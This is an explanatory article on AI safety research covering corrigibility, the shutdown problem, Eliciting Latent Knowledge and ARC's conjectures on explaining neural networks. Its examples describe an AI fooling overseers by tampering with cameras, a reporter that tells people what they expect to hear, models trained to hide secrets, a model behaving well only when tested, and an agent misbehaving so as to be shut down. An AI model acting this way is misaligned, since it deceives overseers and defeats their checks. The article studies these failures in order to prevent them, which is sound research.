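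Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that corrigibility is one simple property rather than a list of separate ones. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making it an AI's overriding objective. The AI would aim to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it, and would have no other goal that could give it a reason to resist. Accepting shutdown, telling the truth and repairing the off switch would all follow from this aim.

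If corrigibility is a single property, there should be a function that measures it. Harms (2024), in *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, accepts this in principle but thinks finding the right concept matters more than training an AI on a formula, because a formula can easily miss the exact idea. He still offers a tentative measure, which relies on a definition of power. Roughly, people have power if the world turns out better by their values when they act on those values than when they act on different ones.

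One problem with this definition is that it measures a difference, which the AI can increase either by helping people get what they want or by making the outcome worse by the standards of values they don't act on. If a person who likes gardens asks for one, the AI could raise the measure by also making the garden as horrible as possible for anyone who would have preferred a car park. In later discussion of the measure's flaws, this was described as the AI's tendency to "ruin the universe for as many as possible".

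Harms has since said that the measure almost certainly fails to capture what he means by corrigibility. He has also come to doubt one of the main arguments for the approach. He had hoped that an almost corrigible AI would help its designers find its remaining faults, so that each version would be closer to the target than the last. This assumes that a small change to a mind makes only a small change to how corrigible it is. If perfect corrigibility needed a different architecture, designers could get close and then be stuck. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him about the approach in October 2025, essentially no one had tested it in practice.

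### Whether this is a well-posed problem

Researchers disagree about which conditions an agent must meet to solve the problem. Soares and colleagues and Thornley forbid the agent to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go further and propose giving an agent shutdown as its goal, which would violate Thornley's requirement. If such an agent escaped human control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that it might misbehave on purpose to make people shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this a less serious problem.

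A machine that does nothing also trivially satisfies many of the conditions. It meets the first four desiderata of 2015 and, if doing nothing counts as harmless, is shutdown instructable. The requirement to be useful must rule out such a machine, but researchers agree least about this requirement. For example, the same DReST agent can be perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure but collect only half the available coins by Thorstad's.

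Soares and colleagues' own version of the problem is impossible to solve if "otherwise maximize U_N" means that the agent must act exactly like a U_N maximizer until somebody presses the button. On the construction site, a U_N maximizer would leave out the shutdown command to gain 0.01, but the fourth desideratum forbids that.

The looser version has no definite answer yet, because nobody has specified how much of U_N the agent should give up to keep itself and its successors under control. Soares and colleagues reject requiring it to maintain control "at all costs", since it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also assume that the programmers can write U_S, although it isn't obvious what shutting down would mean for an agent in charge of a half-finished building. It could mean stopping every crane at once, which could endanger people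 nearby, or staying on for days to make the site safe.

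## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it knows

An off switch protects people only if they know when to press it. An AI system that can predict the consequences of its own plans may already have the information they need. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a system to report that information. The problem is usually called ELK.

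### The vault

In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building's machinery is too complicated for the owners to operate, but they can watch the diamond through a camera. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage.

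Some of the security system's actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The owners could install more cameras, but they would have to keep adding them as the system found ways to fool the new ones.

To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the model that uses this internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't train the reporter on cases of undetectable tampering because they don't know the right answers. The obvious approach is to train it on easy cases, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can spot any tampering, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

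### Two reporters with the same score

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter learns. Christiano and colleagues consider a simple case in which the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. For each point in space, the predictor might have a separate variable for what is there, while a human has a single variable for where the diamond is.

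A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports where it is. A *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor's variables and uses the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Label from humans | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
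| The diamond stays on the pedestal | Present | Present | Present |
| A robber takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it after an obvious attempt to cover the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it after undetectable tampering | No reliable label | Gone | Present |

Both reporters agree with every label in the training data, so their scores are the same. But if people mislabel 100 cases out of 10,000, an accurate direct translator disagrees with those 100 labels, while a perfect human simulator still matches them all. Training would then favour the simulator, and the system could again choose plans that fool people.

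### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test training strategies through a game in which a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation, even an unlikely one, where that strategy would produce a bad reporter. They chose this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon after AI passes that level, and because they can test many strategies on paper in the time one experiment takes.

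One strategy uses a human operator to produce better labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong and the direct translator gets it right.

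The breaker replies with a better simulator that reasons as well as it can using human concepts. It checks all 100 vulnerabilities, so it also gets the operator's cases right. But if the SmartVault later corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands, only the direct translator would report this.

The builder could use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics, perhaps through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The breaker answers that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. With similar computing resources, human understanding could therefore still lag behind the predictor's.

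Another strategy keeps the labels unchanged and penalizes complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people think, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables. If the human model takes 10 million bits to describe and the dictionary takes 1 million, the penalty favours the translator. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or quantum fields, it may take 100 million bits to say which patterns count as a diamond. The human model still takes 10 million, so the penalty now favours the simulator.

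Penalizing computation time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found a possible counterexample to this approach too, but could not rule out that some training set would make honest translation the fastest way to answer.

The central difficulty is ontology identification, which here means matching the predictor's variables to the things people talk about. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier raised this problem for an agent's goals. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK. The rest includes handling predictors that contain goal-directed processes of their own.

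The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required every new entry to answer the counterexamples the organizers had already posted. ARC cautioned that the rules "aren't fully precise" and kept discretion over the awards. Eight people shared $70,000 in the first round, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The problem remained open, and ARC went on to look for mathematical conjectures about explaining neural networks. Christiano had put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

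### What a formal version would need

ELK is unusually clear for a problem about alignment. Its problem statement starts with any model, the loss function that scores it and the algorithm that trains it. A solution must supply a new architecture and training procedure whose result

- takes a similar amount of computation to train and run;
- does the original task about as well;
- never answers a question with A if it unambiguously "knows" that another answer, A′, is better.

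The first two conditions need only a decision about how similar is similar enough. The last depends on what "knows" means. Christiano and colleagues write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge, and they list signs of it instead. For example, the question is about something real with observable effects, the model can predict how people talk about that thing, and some feature of the model's computation improves its predictions by tracking that thing.

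These signs are enough to recognize a clear failure. If a model predicts the footage correctly because it represents a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, and then reports that the diamond is still there, few people would deny that it knew about the swap. But the signs are not a definition, so nobody could use them to prove that a reporter *never* withholds what the model knows. In this respect ELK is the reverse of the Yang–Mills problem, where a construction could win the prize but a refutation would be open to dispute. The lack of a definition is a general problem. Levine's list of what mathematicians still need to supply includes definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in an AI system.

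"Translation" is just as hard to define. Many functions from the predictor's variables to human answers, including the human simulator, fit all the easy cases. A formal version of ELK would have to specify what makes one of these functions the correct translation. In two recent theories, the hidden variables of different models provably correspond under certain conditions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with hidden, or *latent*, variables, which may be completely different. Call Alice's Λ_A and Bob's Λ_B. The theorem uses the following conditions:

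- *Agreement*: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ_A is known, and also once Λ_B is known.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ_A, and so does X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* is a latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural, because we can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, examining one portion gives us almost no further information about portions far away.

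Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. In the exact case, redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ_A. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once the value of Λ_B is fixed. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ_A has just one possible value for each value of Λ_B. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Λ_A.

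The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose that two cameras watch the pedestal, and each frame correctly shows whether the diamond is there with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, so Alice starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Seeing one frame reduces this to 0.47 bits. If X₁ and X₂ are single frames, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent leaves her with at most 0.94 bits, barely less than she started with. If they are batches of nine frames, each batch leaves about 0.005 bits, and the upper bound for Bob's latent falls to about 0.01 bits.

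Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. Even when there is one, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

ELK's hardest cases also seem to violate the theorem's conditions. If a person can see X₁ and X₂, redundancy means that either one already reveals the answer, so a good human simulator would also get it right. If a robber has tampered with both cameras, neither reveals whether the diamond is there. The theorem could help if X₁ and X₂ were parts of the world that people cannot see. But people and the AI would then have to make the same predictions about those parts, which is a demanding condition when the AI understands the physics and people don't.

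### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, covers models with many latent variables. Demski (2025), in the review *Condensation*, explains it by analogy with an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

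Suppose the questions are what each of two working cameras shows. Each camera shows whether the diamond is there and whether its own light is on. The three facts, the diamond's presence and the state of each light, are independent and equally likely to be true or false, so each takes one bit to record.

| Notebooks | Bits fetched for one camera | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One containing everything | 3 | 3 |
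| One for each camera | 2 | 4 |
| One for the diamond and one for each light | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 |

Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum for every set of questions, which makes it a *perfect condensation*. It is also the arrangement that separates the facts as a person would. In the mathematical version, each notebook is a latent variable, and the amount of text in it is the variable's entropy given the more widely shared latent variables above it.

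*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the conditions for a perfect condensation. Any single variable that a latent contributes to must determine that latent, and the latents must form a Bayes net in which the more widely shared ones come first. Two perfect condensations of the same variables must then correspond, though not always latent by latent. For example, one clerk's notebook for a light might record whether the light is on, while another's records whether "the light is on" and "the diamond is present" have the same truth value. Each clerk can work out the other's entry by also consulting the notebook about the diamond. Eisenstat's theorem therefore compares each latent together with all the more widely shared latents above it. Gillen and Chiang show that the matching result for natural latents is a special case of this theorem.

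A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, but it is unclear how often it is useful. Demski points out that some sets of variables have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The theory also doesn't account for how much computation a translation requires, so one could exist but take far too long to carry out. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) defines an "almost perfect" version and illustrates it with sums of dice rolls, but calls for less artificial examples. It also gives reasons to doubt that the colours at different points in a visual scene, which is what a camera in a vault records, have such a condensation. For example, one may need to see a tree's branches to infer its rough shape, so information about the tree is hard to separate from information about its branches.

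### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to train an honest model from the start, which would reduce the need to extract its knowledge afterwards. The model, called the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish facts from reports of what people said. If a flat-earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data record only that the website made the claim. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements appear as plain facts.

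Whenever somebody claims X, the possible explanations must also include the plain statement "X is true", so the Predictor has to learn to give that statement a probability. People can then ask whether the diamond is there separately from asking whether someone would say it is. If this works, the wording of the question determines whether they get the direct translator's answer or the human simulator's.

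The Predictor is "disinterested" because its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people use it. Developers also must not choose between versions based on how each version's predictions affected the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would still carry more than a set level of risk behind the guardrail. At every step of training,

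P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by training loss. C limits the factor by which training can increase the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is proved, but it is useful only if R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates of danger, or very large ones, and that C is small because nothing in training directly rewards harm. They specify what the step that separates facts from reports must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They define honesty relative to what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the training data, so the guarantee does not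 cover hazards the data do not reveal.

Bengio and colleagues claim only partial progress on ELK. When the Predictor reasons at length, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities that feed into its answer. A rationale that doesn't support its conclusion should make these probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. They concede that ELK is "not fully resolved" because the model could hold beliefs it can't put into words. They maintain that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because a dangerous hidden goal would show up either in the explanations or as a pattern of coordinated errors that training would penalize.

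A human simulator could still return in a different form. The Predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "a careful person with good evidence would conclude X". These meanings differ mainly when people cannot tell whether X is true, which is also when ELK is hard. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will learn the factual meaning instead, because a single fact can explain what many different people say, and that this meaning will carry over to subjects with few direct observations. They say both assumptions need empirical testing. They also require a training objective that is lowest for the honest answer. ARC's builders looked for such an objective, but each one they proposed had a counterexample. Even if simulators are very rare among random Predictors, training might still find one easily, in which case C would be large.

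### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can already test methods for drawing out hidden knowledge on a much easier version of the problem. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides a public benchmark of three families of language models, each trained to keep a different kind of secret. Models in the first family have a secret word, such as "gold", those in the second follow an encoded instruction in their input, and those in the third know whether the user is a man or a woman. All of them conceal the secret when asked directly. The methods for uncovering it include searching the models' internal states.

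The researchers planted the secrets, so they can check whether a method has found the right one. People also have words for each secret, which removes the problem of ontology identification. In the vault, nobody has a known answer to check against, and the crucial fact may be about transistors behaving in a way that no human has ever described. The reporter may not be keeping a secret either, because a human simulator has learned to answer as a person would, and a person looking at that footage would say that the diamond was safe.

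## Conjectures about explaining neural networks

After the ELK contest, ARC turned to the more basic problem of explaining why a trained network behaves as it does. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6 solving simple, randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure its success rate by running it and counting the right answers, but nobody can work out that rate by analysing how the model computes its answers. People who don't know why a network works also can't tell which changes in its inputs would make it fail.

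Since 2022, ARC has tried to replace the research goal of explaining a neural network with conjectures that could be refuted. In 2026, an AI model refuted one of them.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Proofs about a network's accuracy tend to be either very long or very weak. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses several proofs that a small trained network reaches at least a certain accuracy. One checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes very many steps. Another is very short but establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between are shorter than the exhaustive check but give a looser lower bound.

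Mathematicians often reach a confident opinion without a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether that kind of reasoning can be made exact. The reasoning relies mainly on the *presumption of independence*. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we multiply the two to estimate the probability of both.

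Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we assume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

The same argument predicts just as many pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of the two is always even. A heuristic argument is therefore always open to correction. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

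Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A program that checks proofs has no opinion until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always has one. It should have six properties:

- its estimate of a constant is that constant;
- its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y;
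- any proof that X is at least 0 has a counterpart among the arguments, after which the estimate of X is never negative;
- irrelevant arguments make no difference;
- repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference;
- if the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator with all six properties. In one of their examples, a circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if two of its AND gates disagree. An estimator that treats every gate's inputs as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, so it estimates the circuit's chance of outputting 1 as 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree. A good estimator would correct its answer when given this fact. Christiano and colleagues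 describe a method that can use such facts, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Requiring every valid argument to improve the estimate would be too strict. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimator guesses 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates were usually 0.1 too high, it should already have lowered them.

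None of this is a conjecture yet, because it relies on undefined terms: "irrelevant," "no reason to think," and the "spurious argument" that a good estimator is supposed to ignore. Christiano and colleagues planned to judge candidates partly on a private collection of test cases, as one would judge software.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Eric Neyman proposed a fully defined statement in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). He started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

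Neyman's version concerns *reversible circuits*, which are built from logic gates and never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Say that C *avoids zeros* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is then:

There is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, and accepts or rejects, such that

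- for every C that avoids zeros, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no such π.

Neyman also suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates and randomly shuffling the wires between layers. Each gate applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions from three bits to three bits.

Avoiding zeros is an outrageous coincidence, as a short calculation shows.

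1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs.
2. If C behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a probability of 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros.
3. If the inputs are roughly independent, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)).
4. Since 1 − x is close to e^(−x) for small x, this is about e^(−2^n).

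With n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. On average 1,024 succeed, and the probability that none does is about 10^(−445).

Some circuits avoid zeros, such as one that flips every bit and so turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that *every* circuit that avoids zeros does so because of some structure that can be described in a reasonably short string. Chance is a poor alternative explanation when n is large. With n = 20, Neyman's recipe can produce fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, and the calculation gives each a probability of about 10^(−455,000) of avoiding zeros by chance.

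The advice need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2^n settings of the scrambled bits matter, and the probability that none of them gives n final zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept some advice for every such circuit where none does. The only pattern in these circuits is that the first n bits stay unchanged, so V will presumably accept that fact as advice, even for circuits of this kind where some setting does give n final zeros. The conjecture permits these mistakes because such circuits are very rare among random ones.

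Neyman discarded two simpler versions of the conjecture. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. A verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit also mostly compute constant functions, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. In the second, the coincidence was that a circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros. Running the circuit on a few inputs no longer helps, but these random circuits still don't behave like random functions. Random reversible circuits do, as far as anyone knows, so the current version uses them. Neyman accepts that somebody might find a trick for this version too, in which case ARC would want to revise it.

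The conjecture is a weakened form of NP = coNP, the statement that whenever a single example can quickly refute a false claim, true claims of the same kind have short proofs. The two would be equivalent if the 99% in the conjecture were 100%. Like the safety claims in Yao's argument, the claim that a circuit avoids zeros is quick to refute with one input but hard to confirm. Most complexity theorists think that NP and coNP are different, but the conjecture could still be true because V only has to reject advice for typical circuits.

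The conjecture is well defined but may never be settled. NP = coNP would imply it, so an unconditional refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and hence that P ≠ NP, which would solve a Millennium Prize problem. Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and so can't be proved from them, because mathematicians could never rule out that some circuit avoids zeros by luck. They could still find a particular V and gather evidence that it works. A refutation that relied on a widely believed assumption would also be informative, and Neyman says that a false conjecture might lead ARC to change direction. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation.

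Dunbar and Aaronson's *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) looks for a version of that conjecture about neural networks. Such a version needs random networks that behave like random functions. Using an approximation for wide networks, the paper shows that this depends on the *activation function* each neuron applies to its input. Different inputs give nearly independent outputs exactly when that function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.40, so the outputs for different inputs become more alike as a ReLU network gets deeper. Subtracting this average from ReLU fixes the problem, and the S-shaped function tanh already averages zero.

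In Dunbar and Aaronson's version, C is a random tanh network with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2^n inputs made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

The conjecture's wording appears to need a repair. Any one output is all negative with probability 2^(−n), so on average one of the 2^n inputs gives such an output. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such output by chance. V would have to accept some advice for each of these networks but reject all advice for 99% of random networks, which is impossible. One repair is to ask only whether the first n/2 entries of an output are all negative. The probability that no input gives such an output would then be about e^(−2^(n/2)), which would make the coincidence outrageous again.

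### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the more practical aim of estimating a network's average output at least as well as one can by running it on random inputs. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues explain in *Competing with sampling* (2025) why this matters for safety. Suppose developers build a detector that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They search for the kinds of input most likely to cause catastrophic outputs, and train the model to produce them less often. For both steps they need to know how often the detector returns 1, but if catastrophic outputs are rare, they may run the model a billion times without seeing one.

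Understanding how the detector works could make it easier to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions are all true, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Estimating this by sampling until catastrophes occur would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total. This shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. If all three had the same cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

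The *matching sampling principle* is a general claim of this kind. For every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's parameters there is an explanation of limited length, such that for any number N the estimator, given the explanation,

- takes no longer than running the network on N random inputs;
- has a squared error no greater, on average, than one would get by averaging those N outputs;
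- is *mechanistic*.

The "explanation" could simply state the answer. To prevent this, Neyman and colleagues give the network an additional input, called the context, and average the error over random contexts. The explanation doesn't depend on the context, so it has to help with many different questions at once. They also have a version for practical use, in which a second program monitors the network's training and builds up the explanation during it. If that took as long as the training itself, the cost of training would double, which they consider a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

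Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivially true, because sampling itself would satisfy it. ARC has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the network and never assumes that the inputs it has checked are typical of the rest. Suppose a function has 1,000 possible inputs, and nothing in the explanation favours an output of 1 over 0. An estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 checked inputs as 1 and the other 900 as one half each, which gives 0.55. If the function does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, but the estimator must not answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

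*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) extends the rule to everything inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule is this strict in order to deal with a model that behaves well whenever people are testing it. Winer also describes the aim as breaking a network into simple pieces that can't conspire. The pieces must be independent as well as simple because deception could lie in how neurons work together, even though a single neuron can't be deceptive. He tells readers that they won't come away with a complete idea of what "mechanistic" means.

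ARC's reason for believing the principle is close to Gowers's. If a network's average output is further from a naive estimate than chance would allow, some structure must be responsible, and an explanation can describe it. Once that structure is explained, the rest is patternless, and the estimator can do no better than check it case by case. For example, suppose that only the first 10 bits of an input, which have 1,024 possible settings, affect the output, and that the output is otherwise patternless. An estimator that uses this fact and has time for 512 runs can check 512 different settings and count the output on the rest as one half, for a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points. Ordinary sampling has a typical error of about 2.2 points, because it wastes some runs on repeated settings and treats its sample as representative. Because this improvement is modest, ARC claims only that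 mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general. It hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have far more structure.

One surprising implication of the principle is that it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the two networks' strategies.

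### A theorem for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove a result of this kind for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every neuron in a layer receives the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs, given its weights, so the estimator can't just report what such networks do on average.

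The average output of a single ReLU neuron over standard normal inputs is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, which is easy to calculate without sampling. In later layers the inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normal, so Wu and colleagues describe each layer by its *cumulants*. These are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher cumulants that measure how far the distribution is from normal. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates approximate cumulants layer by layer until it reaches the output. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a more accurate answer.

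For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

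The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test it used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For an event rarer than 1 in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing that the event never happens. The method's typical error stayed below 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer than that.

This theorem has been proved, but the problem it addresses has little to do with trained models. A network with random weights has no learned structure to point out, so the estimator needs no explanation, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes. Wu and colleagues also used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once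 the weights start to change. They suggest treating a partly trained network as a structured part plus a random part, but leave this to future work. It is also unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the permitted error is tiny. The Alignment Research Center has opened a contest with AIcrowd to improve on its estimators for random MLPs.

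### The December 2026 counterexample

ARC also tried to avoid defining "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, by a margin they could state exactly, and they report the outcome in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026).

Their measure, *cumulative squared error*, adds up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so sampling's total is infinite. For the total to be finite, an estimator's squared error has to be smaller than sampling's by slightly more than a factor of ln N, which is only about 14 at a million samples.

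A finite total is a purely formal property. If the conjecture had been true, researchers might have been able to search for mechanistic estimators by looking for ones with a finite total, and AI systems are much better at working towards formal targets than informal ones. The substitute would still have been imperfect, because *quasi-Monte Carlo* methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have a finite total too but are not mechanistic.

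Hilton and colleagues found estimators with a finite total for several problems. One estimates what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, and another estimates the covariance of the output of a series of linear operations, even in the worst case. After about six months, when they were about to release the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture during a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. In the counterexample, inputs follow long chains of random maps to a final state, which determines the output. Hilton and colleagues verified it in Lean. They have not written it up properly, but are confident that it is a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

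The statement it refutes counts *queries*, meaning each time an estimator consults a source of random values. The main conjecture in their paper counts computation instead. Hilton and colleagues call that conjecture "very likely false" rather than refuted, because a full refutation may require an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to compute.

The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, since an estimator can match sampling without beating it. It also doesn't affect the theorem about wide random networks or the no-coincidence conjecture. But it seems to count against a bolder claim that Christiano had attributed to ARC in August, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on *all* problems. Hilton and colleagues call the result only a small setback for their more deeply held conjectures, but a larger one for the hope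 of finding a simple formal substitute for the principle.

The principle's survival is weak evidence for it, because it is less precise than the ARC conjecture that was refuted. Sampling always meets the requirements on time and error, so a refutation would have to show that every *mechanistic* estimator fails, and the principle's defenders could dispute which estimators count as mechanistic.

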